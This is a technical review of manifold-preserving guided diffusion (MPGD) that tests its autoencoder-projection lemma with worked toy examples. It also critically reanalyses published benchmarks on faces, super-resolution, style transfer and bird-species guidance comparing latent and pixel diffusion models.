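No network can satisfy the assumption about the diffusion model. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the image $(1,0)$ with noise $(0,1)$ and the image $(0,0)$ with noise $(1,1)$ produce the same noisy sample, so a network given only the sample can't return both noises. At best, it can predict the average noise, which makes the clean estimate an average of the possible images.

On a flat manifold, this averaging does no harm. An average of points on $\mathcal M$ is still on $\mathcal M$, the predicted noise is still exact in the normal directions, and Theorem 1 still holds. If the manifold is curved, averages leave it. For example, the midpoint between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on the unit circle lies 0.29 inside the circle. Early in sampling, the average covers nearly all the data and falls near the center, where no direction is tangent to the manifold. *Harpoon* (2026), a paper on guidance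 for tabular data, makes a similar objection to an earlier proof by Chung et al., whose analysis of noisy samples He et al. extend. The average is over the whole manifold, so the manifold has to be flat everywhere, not just near one point.

Theorem 1 is therefore best read as an approximation that improves with small steps and late in sampling, when few clean images could have produced the noisy sample. It also doesn't provide a way to obtain a gradient tangent to the manifold.

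### The gap in Lemma 4

Theorem 2 has to supply the tangent gradient. Let $J_E$ and $J_D$ be the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. Each column of $J_D$ describes how the image changes when one number in the code changes. With a perfect autoencoder these columns are tangent to $\mathcal M$, because every code decodes to a point on it. By the chain rule, MPGD-AE's gradient is

$$\nabla_x L\big(D(E(x))\big) = J_E^{\top} J_D^{\top}\,\nabla L,$$

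where $\nabla L$ is the loss gradient at the reconstruction. The last matrix to act is $J_E^\top$, so the gradient is always a combination of the rows of $J_E$. Theorem 2 therefore needs the encoder's rows to be tangent too.

He et al. derive this from $E(D(z)) = z$. Differentiating both sides gives $J_E J_D = I$, which is correct. They then conclude in Lemma 4 that the rows of $J_E$ and the columns of $J_D$ span the same space. In the proof, they treat each decoder column as a rescaled copy of the matching encoder row because their inner product is 1. But two vectors with an inner product of 1 can point in different directions, for example $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$.

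A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$ and the guidance loss is

$$L(x) = \tfrac12 (x_1 - 3)^2 - 5x_2.$$

On real images the second term is zero, and the loss is lower when $x_1$ is closer to 3. Off the line, guidance can exploit the reward by raising $x_2$ to lower the loss. At the starting point $(1,0)$ the gradient is $(-2,-5)$, so a raw pixel step of size 0.1 reaches $(1.2,\,0.5)$.

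Now add an autoencoder with a single number as its code:

$$D(z) = (z, 0), \qquad E(x) = x_1 + a\,x_2.$$

For every value of $a$, the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, its decoder's range is the line, and $E(D(z)) = z$. MPGD-AE's loss is $\tfrac12(x_1 + a x_2 - 3)^2$, whose gradient at $(1,0)$ is $-2\,(1,a)$, so the step reaches $(1.2,\,0.2a)$. If $a=0$, the result is $(1.2,\,0)$, which is on the line, consistent with Theorem 2. If $a=2$, it is $(1.2,\,0.4)$, almost as far off the line as the raw step.

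The encoder causes this because its output rises twice as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$. The reward's flaw plays no part, since every reconstruction has $x_2=0$ and the term $-5x_2$ vanishes whatever its coefficient. After the step, the code is $1.2 + 2(0.4) = 2$, and the loss of the reconstruction has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Moving along the line to $x_1 = 1.2$ would have lowered it only to 1.62. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change in $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is 0 in every real image.

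Repeating the step without denoising in between makes the image converge to $(1.4,\,0.8)$. At that point the code is 3 and the reconstruction's loss is zero, but $x_1$ has moved only a fifth of the way from 1 to 3. MPGD-AE has replaced an exploit of the reward with an exploit of the encoder.

### The missing condition

Lemma 4 becomes true if the encoder does not respond to normal changes, so that $J_E\,n = 0$ for every normal direction $n$. Equivalently, the round trip $J_D J_E$ must be an orthogonal projection, which removes exactly the normal part of a change. In the example, this means $a = 0$. With $a = 2$, the round trip is an oblique projection, which still sends every point to the line, but at a slant.

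He and colleagues call the encoder and decoder a "pseudoinverse pair". If this meant that $J_E$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $J_D$, the orthogonality condition would hold, and so would Lemma 4. But they use the phrase only to conclude that $E(D(z)) = z$, which is a weaker property. The theorem is thus easy to repair mathematically by adding an assumption.

It is less clear that real encoders meet the added assumption. If the training images lie exactly on the line, the reconstruction error is zero for every $a$, so training does not favor $a=0$. If they scatter around the line with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error is $(1+a^2)s^2$, which is smallest at $a=0$. But at $s = 0.01$, the error is only 0.0004 higher for $a=2$ than for $a=0$. Training thus constrains the encoder least in the directions in which real images hardly vary, which are the directions that matter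 here. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones would constrain the encoder more.

He and colleagues used a real autoencoder, VQGAN, and measured inner products near 0 between the guidance gradient and the diffusion model's score. This is weak evidence that the gradient is tangent to the manifold, because even two random unit vectors in a space of 196,608 dimensions, the size of a 256 by 256 color image, typically have an inner product of about 0.002. The measurement rules out a gradient that points mainly along the score, but the score is only one direction, and the gradient could still have a large component spread over thousands of other directions normal to the manifold.

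MPGD-Z avoids the gap because no gradient passes through the encoder. In the example, $E(1,0) = 1$, the latent step moves the code to 1.2, and the decoder returns $(1.2,\,0)$ for every $a$. The proof of Proposition 3 cites Lemma 4, but the lemma is unnecessary because every code decodes to a point on $\mathcal M$ if the decoder's range is $\mathcal M$.

A sensitive encoder can still produce a wrong update when the clean estimate starts off the manifold. Suppose the estimate is $(1,\,0.5)$ and $a=2$. The encoder returns 2 instead of 1, and the latent step moves the code to 2.1. Decoding gives $(2.1,\,0)$, which is on the line, but the content has changed by 1.1 instead of the 0.2 that guidance from the correct code would have produced. Adding back the reconstruction error, as He and colleagues do in practice, gives $(1.1,\,0.5)$. This removes the large jump, but the image is off the line again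 and its content has changed by only 0.1, half as much as it should.

### Projections that are orthogonal by construction

A program can also compute the tangent directions without relying on the encoder's gradient. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) takes them from the decoder's Jacobian and projects vectors onto the space they span. The orthogonal projection of a gradient onto this space is

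$$P\,\nabla_x L, \qquad P = J_D\,(J_D^{\top}J_D)^{-1}J_D^{\top}.$$

In the example, this gives $(1.2,\,0)$ for every $a$. The computation is hard to do with a large decoder. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns 16,384 numbers into 786,432, so its Jacobian has about 13 billion entries and takes up about 52 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A program could avoid storing the matrix, but it would then need many passes through the decoder for each guidance step.

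*GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the tangent directions from a generative flow, without an autoencoder or a Jacobian. It adds small random changes to the starting noise, runs each version through the flow, and finds the main directions in which the resulting images differ. The projection onto those directions is orthogonal by construction. The bound on its error shrinks when the images vary strongly along the manifold. Truncation and the geometry of the region around the manifold add to the bound.

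*Harpoon* relies on the denoiser instead of an autoencoder. Its theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the noisy sample, which passes through the diffusion model, and explicitly assumes that the denoiser projects orthogonally onto the manifold. Lemma 4 lacks this assumption, which is more plausible for a denoiser than for an autoencoder. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix, which is symmetric, so its rows and columns span the same directions. MPGD loses this property because its shortcut skips the gradient through the denoiser.

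*ManifoldGD* (2026), which uses guided diffusion to build small synthetic training sets, splits the guidance into tangent and normal parts by orthogonal projection. It notes that keeping only the tangent part, as a strict projection does, can smooth images too much because it limits exploration of valid regions of the manifold.

### When the decoder can produce unrealistic images

In the example so far, the decoder could produce only points on the line. Real decoders are less restricted. Give the code a second number:

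$$D(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\; k z_2).$$

From here on, $k$ is the decoder gain in the normal direction. Every real image has $z_2 = 0$, but codes with $z_2 \neq 0$ now decode to points off the line. At $(1,0)$ the gradient with respect to the code is $(-2,\,-5k)$. A latent step of size 0.1 moves the code to $(1.2,\,0.5k)$, which decodes to the image $(1.2,\,0.5k^2)$.

The square appears because a small latent step of size $c$ changes the image by about $-c\,J_D J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_x L$, as with MPGD-Z, and $J_D J_D^{\top}$ multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by $k^2$.

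| Gain $k$ | Change in code $z_2$ | Change in image $x_2$ | Compared with the raw pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the same |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 times |

A gain below 1 damps the exploit, but a gain above 1 amplifies it, so latent guidance can leave the data manifold faster than pixel guidance does.

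Damping the change in $x_2$ also does not eliminate it. For any nonzero $k$, the decoder's range is the entire plane, so it can output any point. At $k = 0.1$, a hundred steps would raise $x_2$ to 0.5, the value the raw step reached at once. Whether this happens depends on how much of each small increase the diffusion model removes before the next one.

To keep the update near the manifold, the decoder's gain $k$ in the normal direction must be small relative to its gain along the manifold. If the decoder multiplies $z_1$ by $m$, the step moves the image by $(0.2m^2,\,0.5k^2)$. With $m = k = 0.1$, both components are a hundredth of those in the raw step. A user who then raises the guidance strength a hundredfold to get a visible effect recovers the raw step exactly, including the exploit.

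With this decoder, MPGD-AE takes the raw step to $(1.2,\,0.5)$ whatever the gain. The matching encoder is $E(x) = (x_1,\,x_2/k)$, so the autoencoder reconstructs every point in the plane exactly and filters nothing. The loss of the reconstruction is therefore the same as the loss of the image. MPGD-AE works only to the extent that the autoencoder reconstructs unrealistic images badly, so a more accurate autoencoder could make a worse filter.

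The orthogonal projection $P$ also gives $(1.2,\,0.5)$, because it fully preserves every direction the decoder can produce, even weakly. Of the three, only the product $J_D J_D^\top$, which is not a projection, helps keep the update on the data manifold, and it does so when its gain is low.

### Decoder range and data manifold

If $E(D(z)) = z$ held for every code, no two codes could decode to the same image, and the decoder range would have as many dimensions as the code. For Stable Diffusion that is 16,384 dimensions, while the earlier estimate for ImageNet's images was about 25, and even a true value of 1,000 would not match. Two parts of the perfect-autoencoder assumption thus contradict each other unless the code has exactly as many numbers as real images have independent directions. *TAG* (2025) more accurately describes MPGD's target as the tangent space of an "AE-defined" (autoencoder-defined)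 manifold.

The difference undermines Proposition 4. Its proof assumes that every code decodes to a point on $\mathcal M$. The latent diffusion process stays within the space of codes, so the finished image is on $\mathcal M$. This argument doesn't depend on the loss, the guidance strength or the diffusion model, so it would apply equally to a code of random numbers. If Stable Diffusion's decoder met the assumption, random codes would decode to realistic photographs, and realism would not require a diffusion model. Without the assumption, the proof shows only that the finished image lies in the decoder range, which is true of any decoded image.

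*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) nevertheless builds on the claim. It steers latent models away from unsafe images and relies on their built-in autoencoder to keep the gradient tangent to the data manifold, citing the result for flat manifolds. Both papers also write the guidance in pixel space as the decoded gradient, $D(\nabla_z L)$. This treats a direction of change as if it were a latent code, which makes sense only for a linear decoder. For a real decoder, the change in the image is approximately proportional to $J_D\nabla_z L$.

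### Changing the starting noise of a flow model

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument without an autoencoder. It leaves every sampling step of a flow model unchanged and optimizes only the starting noise. Each iteration generates an image, calculates its loss, backpropagates through the entire sampler and adjusts the noise. The full optimization typically takes 5 to 15 minutes per image.

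A small gradient step on the noise changes the image in proportion to $-JJ^\top\nabla_x L$, the same formula as for a decoder, except that $J$ is now the Jacobian of the whole sampler. Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that, for an ideally trained model, $J$ combines the covariances of the possible clean images at successive noise levels, so it tends to have high gain in directions in which the data vary and low gain in others. In one example, they recovered a photograph of a bulbul from 90% of its pixels, and the intermediate images showed other kinds of bulbul.

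Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026) extend the method to proteins and justify it geometrically in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*. They treat the sampler as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from the noise space to the data manifold. By their Theorem 1, a gradient step on the noise is equivalent to a gradient step along the data manifold, up to corrections proportional to the square of the step size. Distances along the manifold depend on how far the noise has to move. They conclude that the method keeps samples "on-manifold by construction".

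The theorem assumes that the sampler's range is the data manifold, much as Proposition 4 does for the decoder. But a flow model's noise has the same dimension as its output, and a diffeomorphism can't map a $d$-dimensional space onto a lower-dimensional manifold. Ben-Hamu and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, exactly one starting noise leads to each point in the output space. For a pixel model, that space includes every image of static, so staying within the model's range is no restriction.

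In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, an earlier paper on explaining classifiers, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues distinguish generative models that provide exactly diffeomorphic coordinates from those that do so only approximately. An autoencoder that compresses images can't be exactly invertible over all of pixel space. Unlike a flow, it therefore restricts images to the decoder's range, but images in that range may not all lie on the data manifold.

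For a flow, protection against leaving the data manifold has to come from the gain, which Winkler and colleagues rely on when they use the Jacobian. They expect the sampler to have low gain in directions where the data are tightly concentrated, so that the high-gain directions approximate the tangent space. This is reasonable for a well-trained model, and a toy experiment with rotations on an S-shaped surface supported it. But it means that an update stays on the manifold only to a degree.

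The same applies to their comparison with methods that intervene during sampling, such as MPGD. They argue that changing the starting point keeps the sample on the "learned manifold", while changing intermediate steps doesn't guarantee this. But with a deterministic, invertible sampler, every altered intermediate sample corresponds to some starting noise, so both approaches can reach the same images. They differ in how unusual that starting noise would be.

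### How a learned manifold can differ from the true one

Unusual noise is harder to detect than it might seem. Suppose the sampler is $g(z_1,z_2) = (z_1,\,0.1z_2)$, which turns standard Gaussian noise into data with standard deviation 1 along the line and 0.1 across it. After a hundred steps on the example loss, $x_2$ is 0.5, so $z_2$ is 5. That is five standard deviations from the mean, which would almost never happen by chance.

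Ben-Hamu and colleagues suggest an optional penalty that keeps the noise near its typical length, about $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. In two dimensions, this would catch a single coordinate of 5. In a noise array of 16,384 numbers, the squared length is normally about 16,384, give or take 181, and such a coordinate adds only about 25, so it would barely change the penalty.

The learned set can also have the wrong shape. A continuous decoder turns a connected space of codes into a connected set of images. If photographs of goldfinches and trucks form separate clusters, the decoder's range has to include images between them that belong to neither. Holes in the data cause a similar problem. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) tested two generative models on three-dimensional data with an empty region in the middle. An invertible flow represented the hole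 poorly, and plain gradient descent in an autoencoder's latent space strayed from the data. The paper's remedy is to change how the optimizer measures distance, so that paths through regions with little data count as longer.

A model can assign a higher likelihood to a less realistic image. Ben-Hamu and colleagues compared an ImageNet photograph with a copy whose central square they had blanked out. Their flow model assigned 2.02 bits per dimension to the photograph and 1.84 to the damaged copy. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so optimizing for likelihood would have favored the damaged copy.

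Winkler and colleagues tested the method on proteins by pushing the backbone angles toward a target region. It got 91.3% of the amino acids there, compared with 63.3% for carefully tuned guidance. Designability, a standard check on whether some amino-acid sequence would fold into the generated structure, generally stayed close to that of the model's ordinary samples. But at a learning rate of 1.0 it dropped significantly, while the share of amino acids in the target region rose only marginally. The drop means that the sampler does not always produce realistic proteins.

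## Did projection make guided images more realistic in published tests?

The proofs assume a perfect autoencoder, so only experiments can show how well a real one works. The experiments by He and colleagues appeared in a November 2023 preprint, then in a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They call the use of an autoencoder in MPGD-AE and MPGD-Z "projection." In their main test on faces, projection made the images slightly more realistic but less close to the target.

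### Matching a face

The task was to generate faces resembling given photographs. He and colleagues used a pixel model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and generated 1,000 faces per method, with 50 sampling steps each. The guidance loss was the distance between the features that ArcFace, a face-recognition network, extracts from the generated face and from the photograph. They measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. Lower is better for both the ArcFace distance and KID.

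| Method | Identity loss | KID |
|---|---|---|
| MPGD, no autoencoder | 0.5163 | 0.0473 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.5309 | 0.0467 |
| FreeDoM | 0.5690 | 0.0452 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.5791 | 0.0445 |
| LGD-MC | 0.6783 | 0.0448 |
| No guidance | 1.3914 | 0.0442 |

LGD-MC is an older method that averages the loss over several noisy copies of the clean estimate. Neither LGD-MC nor FreeDoM uses an autoencoder here.

Guiding with the plain shortcut raised KID by 0.0031 over unguided sampling. MPGD-AE avoided about 20% of that increase, and MPGD-Z avoided about 90%. But their improvements in identity loss were smaller than the shortcut's, by 2% for MPGD-AE and 7% for MPGD-Z.

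That looks like a good trade, but the amounts are small. Even the plain shortcut raised KID by only 7%, so an autoencoder had little damage to prevent. "Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the whole benefit of MPGD-AE, a difference of 0.0006, is more than chance.

Guidance was minimizing the identity loss, so that loss can't reveal whether guidance exploited blind spots in ArcFace. Testing the faces with a second face-recognition network could have shown whether they looked more like the photographs. In the preprint, He and colleagues note that ArcFace recognizes people by their facial landmarks, which makes it very hard to guide features such as skin tone.

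### Better images or weaker guidance?

MPGD-Z may have produced more realistic faces only because it guided them less. Checking this would require weakening the plain shortcut's guidance until its identity loss matched MPGD-Z's 0.5791, then comparing KID. "Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" doesn't report such a test for faces.

If KID rose in proportion to the improvement in identity loss, the figures in the paper's table would put the weakened shortcut's KID at roughly 0.0471. MPGD-Z's lower KID of 0.0445 would then be a real advantage at equal reward.

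But the relationship probably isn't proportional. When the identity loss is already low, stronger guidance may distort the image a lot while reducing the loss only slightly. The other methods fit this pattern. KID stays between 0.0442 and 0.0448 as the identity loss falls from 1.39 to 0.58, then climbs steeply. FreeDoM falls between MPGD-AE and MPGD-Z on both measures without using an autoencoder. A single trade-off curve could pass close to all six points, in which case projection would only have moved the result along the curve. Six points from different methods can't establish that such a curve exists, but weaker guidance remains a plausible explanation.

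The guidance weights don't settle the question, partly because the two versions of the paper report different values. The preprint gives a weight of 0.0015 for the plain shortcut and 0.015 for both projected variants. The conference version gives 0.015 for all three, although both versions report the same results. If the preprint is correct, the shortcut achieved the lowest identity loss with a tenth of the weight, so passing the gradient through the autoencoder must have weakened its effect considerably. If the conference version is correct, the guidance strengths could still differ, because the size of MPGD-Z's update depends on the decoder gain.

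He et al. also observed that their methods kept the overall geometry of the unguided face and changed only features relevant to the reference. They took this as a sign that guidance was moving the image along tangent directions, but weak guidance would also preserve the geometry.

Later papers on other methods show how to make a fairer comparison. Lee and Lee compared diffusion models across a range of guidance strengths for DPS, LGD and FreeDoM, rather than at one setting, by how closely their images resembled real photographs of birds. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) searched for the best strength separately for each baseline. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) instead matched the size of the updates. Its control replaced the reward gradient with the classifier-free guidance direction, scaled to the same size at every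 step. The control improved some scores but fell far short of the reward gradient, so the direction of the update mattered as well as its size. One could test MPGD the same way, by scaling the raw and projected gradients to equal length and checking whether the projected one still gave more realistic faces.

### Restoring small, noisy photographs

He et al. report a larger benefit in super-resolution. They took 1,000 face photographs from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits, shrank them from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, and added noise. They then used guidance to recover the originals, with 20, 50 and 100 sampling steps. Besides KID, they measured LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to compare each restored image with its original.

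All three pixel variants of MPGD beat DPS, LGD-MC and MCG (an earlier method for restoring images) on every measure. He and colleagues show the results in a graph and say projection improved realism "by a large margin". The three variants had equal guidance weights, so the question of unequal strength remains open.

An autoencoder should help with this task because guidance pushes noise into the image. The guidance loss is lowest when shrinking the restored image reproduces the small photograph exactly, including its noise. An autoencoder trained on clean photographs reconstructs this noise poorly, so it filters some of it out of the gradient. The failures He and colleagues describe in the preprint fit this explanation. With few sampling steps, noise-like patterns remained in images with mostly white backgrounds, and projection reduced them but usually not enough.

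This is evidence that projection can remove noise, but it may not carry over to learned rewards. A pattern that fools a classifier doesn't have to look like random noise, and an autoencoder might reproduce it well. Super-resolution also leaves less room for exploitation, because the small photograph already determines most of the content.

Another comparison shows that realistic detail can be wrong. The Denoising Diffusion Null-space Model (DDNM) is built to restore images damaged by a known linear operation. He and colleagues compared a simplified version of it with MPGD-Z on FFHQ super-resolution, using the same diffusion model for both. They measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the pixel-by-pixel error falls.

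| Sampling steps | DDNM | MPGD-Z | MPGD-Z's squared error relative to DDNM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.53 | 25.40 | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 29.38 | 25.40 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 29.47 | 24.97 | 2.8 times |

DDNM's images were often too smooth or had faint circular patterns, while MPGD's had more realistic detail. But DDNM tended to preserve shapes better, and He and colleagues acknowledge that MPGD "hallucinates small details more". PSNR favors smooth images because a blurry guess is usually closer to the true image than a sharp but incorrect one, so more realistic images can have a lower PSNR.

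The invented detail could come from the decoder covering up errors with convincing texture, as hypothesized, or equally from the diffusion model, which also fills in what the small photograph lacks. A PSNR for the plain shortcut would help distinguish between these explanations, but He and colleagues report one only for MPGD-Z.

### Applying a painting's style

He and colleagues tested MPGD-LDM on Stable Diffusion, a latent model. They made 1,000 random pairs, each with a text prompt and a picture from WikiArt, a collection of artworks, and asked for images that followed the prompt in the picture's style. The style loss compares correlations between features from CLIP's image network, and the CLIP score measures how well the result matches the prompt. The table also lists the strength of classifier-free guidance toward the prompt.

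| Method | Classifier-free guidance | Style loss (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style guidance | not given | 761.0 | 31.61 |
| FreeDoM | 5.0 | 498.8 | 30.14 |
| MPGD-LDM | 2.5 | 493.5 | 26.98 |
| MPGD-LDM | 5.0 | 459.8 | 27.08 |
| MPGD-LDM | 7.5 | 441.0 | 26.61 |
| LGD-MC | 5.0 | 404.0 | 21.16 |

He and colleagues used the setting of 7.5 for their main comparison and concluded that MPGD-LDM finds a "sweet spot" between style and prompt. The results at 2.5 allow a comparison at nearly equal style loss, where FreeDoM follows the prompt better, with a CLIP score of 30.14 against 26.98 for MPGD-LDM. This comparison is imperfect because the style losses were matched by weakening the prompt guidance instead of the style guidance. A weaker style weight might have given MPGD-LDM a higher CLIP score.

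Human raters had only a slight overall preference for MPGD-LDM. They chose it over FreeDoM by 49% to 45% and over LGD-MC by 53% to 43%. The remaining comparisons were draws. For this study, He and colleagues generated 100 images per method. If each image received one vote, both margins could easily be due to chance. Raters clearly favored FreeDoM for following the prompt, by 66% to 32%.

These results don't show whether the decoder makes guided images more realistic, because every method guided the same latent model through the same decoder. The study also has no measure of realism comparable to KID. A realistic image can still miss the requested style. In one failure from the preprint, MPGD-LDM was given a realistic painting as the style reference and produced what looked like a photograph. He and colleagues suspect that the style loss did not distinguish between the two.

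### The inner product as a measure of realism

Besides scoring finished images, He and colleagues tried to measure departure from the data manifold during sampling, using the inner product between the guidance gradient and the diffusion model's score. The score $s$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so for a small step $\delta$,

$$\log p(x+\delta) \approx \log p(x) + s\cdot\delta.$$

If $s\cdot\delta$ is near 0, the step hardly changes the image's likelihood under the model. There is also a geometric reason for the measure. He and colleagues cite earlier work that found the score becomes perpendicular to the data manifold as the noise disappears, so a step tangent to the manifold should have an inner product of 0 with the score.

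An inner product near 0 between a guidance step and the score is only weak evidence that the step is tangent to the manifold, because random directions also give values near 0. A large value doesn't prove that a step does harm, either. If an image lies slightly off the manifold, the score points back toward it. A guidance step in that direction would make the image more realistic, even though its inner product with the score would be as far from 0 as possible.

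The measure is least informative early in sampling, when the noise is strong and the score need not be perpendicular to the manifold. DPS had its largest values at this stage. The shortcut's moderate values near the end are easier to interpret, but the measure's link to realism is still indirect, because He and colleagues did not test whether runs with smaller inner products produced images with lower KID.

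### Independent tests of MPGD-Z

Shen and colleagues used MPGD-Z as a baseline for their own method in 2024. They guided a CelebA-HQ model with 1,000 each of segmentation maps (outlines of regions such as hair and skin), sketches and text descriptions, using 100 sampling steps. They measured the distance from the target and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a metric related to KID, and lower values are better for both.

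| Target and measure | Universal guidance | LGD-MC | FreeDoM | MPGD-Z | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation maps, distance | 2247.2 | 2088.5 | 1657.0 | 1976.0 | 1575.7 |
| Segmentation maps, FID | 39.91 | 38.99 | 38.65 | 39.81 | 33.31 |
| Sketches, distance | 52.15 | 49.46 | 34.21 | 37.23 | 30.41 |
| Sketches, FID | 47.20 | 54.47 | 52.18 | 54.18 | 41.26 |
| Text, distance | 12.08 | 11.84 | 11.17 | 10.78 | 10.72 |
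| Text, FID | 44.27 | 41.74 | 46.13 | 42.45 | 41.25 |

MPGD-Z had no consistent advantage in realism over methods without an autoencoder. FreeDoM's images were more realistic and closer to the target for segmentation maps and sketches, but MPGD-Z did better on both measures for text. Because the same method did better on both measures in each comparison, unequal guidance strength is less of a concern here.

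Shen and colleagues' method did best on all six measures. It is FreeDoM with their gradient averaging and a step length that adapts to the size of the gradient. These changes lowered FID by 5 to 11 points compared with FreeDoM. On these tasks, then, improving the gradient and step size helped more than MPGD-Z's autoencoder did. However, Shen and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and their results do not isolate the effect of projection because they did not run the plain shortcut on these images.

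Shen and colleagues also guided an ImageNet model with text prompts and scored the images with a larger version of CLIP than the one used for guidance. MPGD-Z scored 25.1, above LGD-MC (24.3) but below universal guidance (25.7), FreeDoM (25.9) and the team's own method (27.7). In the example images, FreeDoM and universal guidance sometimes produced badly shaped objects, which the team attributes to adversarial gradients, while MPGD-Z tended to leave out parts of the prompt. These omissions are roughly what one would expect if projection weakened guidance, but they would also occur if the autoencoder removed useful parts of the gradient along with harmful ones.

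Shen and colleagues could not use MPGD-Z for human motion because there was no autoencoder for the data. They report that the plain shortcut performed poorly.

### Why later papers say little about projection

MPGD appears often in later work, but usually without its autoencoder. *TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for training-free guidance and tests it with 7 diffusion models on 16 tasks. *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) lists MPGD among the methods that TFG combines, but describes only MPGD's shortcut, which is to optimize the clean estimate directly and avoid backpropagation through the diffusion model. If TFG also includes only the shortcut, its benchmark does not test projection.

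Rewards trained on human preferences would be a harder test, since they are complicated networks with many possible flaws to exploit. Several papers on such rewards compare other methods:

| Paper | Rewards used for guidance | Guidance or noise-optimization methods named for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) | Aesthetic Score, HPSv2, PickScore | LGD |
| *Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) | HPSv2, PickScore, Aesthetic Score | DPS, DNO |
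| *Direct Trajectory Optimization* (2026) | HPSv2 | DNO |

DNO, the method in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), optimizes the noise that goes into sampling and scores the finished image. The paper reports that LGD performed poorly with preference rewards and argues that the gradients of these rewards cannot be estimated without generating the finished image. MPGD also scores an unfinished estimate, so it may have the same weakness. An autoencoder would not fix this, because encoding and decoding a blurry estimate does not show what the finished image will look like.

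*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) guides Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one reward and evaluates the results with others as well, a check that He and colleagues' face experiment lacks. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also guides with one reward, HPSv2, and reports four other scores, on models that include Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. All of these are latent models, so MPGD-AE and MPGD-Z have no obvious role in them. The relevant comparison for preference rewards is therefore between guiding a latent model and guiding a pixel model.

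## Do latent diffusion models stay realistic under guidance where pixel models fail?

If the latent space strongly regularized guidance, a latent model should tolerate stronger guidance than a pixel model of similar quality. In July 2026, Lee and Lee compared two latent models with two pixel models. One pixel model gave the best results of the four on birds, while the other broke down. Lee and Lee attribute the differences mainly to what each network predicts, rather than to whether it works on pixels or latent codes.

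### Guiding toward 143 bird species

All four models generate 256 by 256 pixel images of ImageNet classes, and their unguided images have similar FID scores. JiT-H, from Li and He, works on pixels and predicts the clean image. PixelFlow also works on pixels but predicts the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. SiT and DiT denoise latent codes of 4,096 numbers. SiT predicts the velocity and DiT predicts the noise.

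Classifier-free guidance steered each model toward a broad ImageNet class, such as hummingbirds. A bird classifier then supplied a DPS gradient toward one of 143 species, such as the ruby-throated hummingbird. For the latent models, this gradient passed through the decoder. Lee and Lee used a second classifier, which played no part in guidance, to check whether the finished image showed the right species. They generated 64 images per species, or 9,152 per setting, at several guidance strengths for each model.

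They also introduced a new measure of realism, child FID, which compares the guided images with photographs from a bird-species collection. It should fall as guidance produces more lifelike examples of the species and rise if guidance damages the images. Ordinary FID compares generated images with ImageNet as a whole, so it can get worse when guidance succeeds, because pictures of a few species resemble ImageNet less than varied pictures do.

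| Model | Space, prediction | Child FID, unguided | Child FID near 26.6% accuracy | Lowest Child FID | Child FID at strongest guidance | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | pixel, clean image | 41.0 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 26.9% |
| SiT | latent, velocity | 41.6 | 34.7 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 27.6% |
| DiT | latent, noise | 42.8 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 29.6% |
| PixelFlow | pixel, velocity | 44.1 | not reached | 36.2 | 47.7 | 20.5% |

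At about 26.6% accuracy, the pixel model JiT-H had a better (lower) Child FID than both latent models, by 5.2 points over DiT and 1.8 over SiT. JiT-H was already 1.8 points ahead of DiT before guidance, but it also improved the most with guidance. Its Child FID fell by 8.1 points, compared with 6.9 for SiT and 4.7 for DiT.

PixelFlow's results fit better with the idea that a latent space helps keep guided images realistic. As guidance got stronger, its Child FID improved to 36.2 and then rose to 47.7, worse than with no guidance, while its accuracy fell to 18.1%. SiT is the natural comparison because it also predicts the velocity. Under gentle guidance the two models were nearly identical, both with a Child FID of 38.1 and an ordinary FID of 6.5. Of the two, only SiT kept gaining accuracy under stronger guidance.

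However, Lee and Lee did not push SiT as far as PixelFlow. PixelFlow's ordinary FID was 11.7 when its Child FID was lowest and 28.2 when it broke down. SiT's ordinary FID was only 12.5 at its strongest setting, so it might also have broken down under stronger guidance. The two models can't be compared by guidance strength, because the same setting has a different effect in each.

### Realism and variety

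Child FID is a weak test of whether guidance produced the right species. Lee and Lee pooled all 9,152 images and compared them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 species, not just the 143 they had targeted, so a convincing picture of the wrong bird raises the score only slightly. The photographs are also cropped to make the bird fill at least half the frame, so guidance could lower Child FID partly by making the birds larger.

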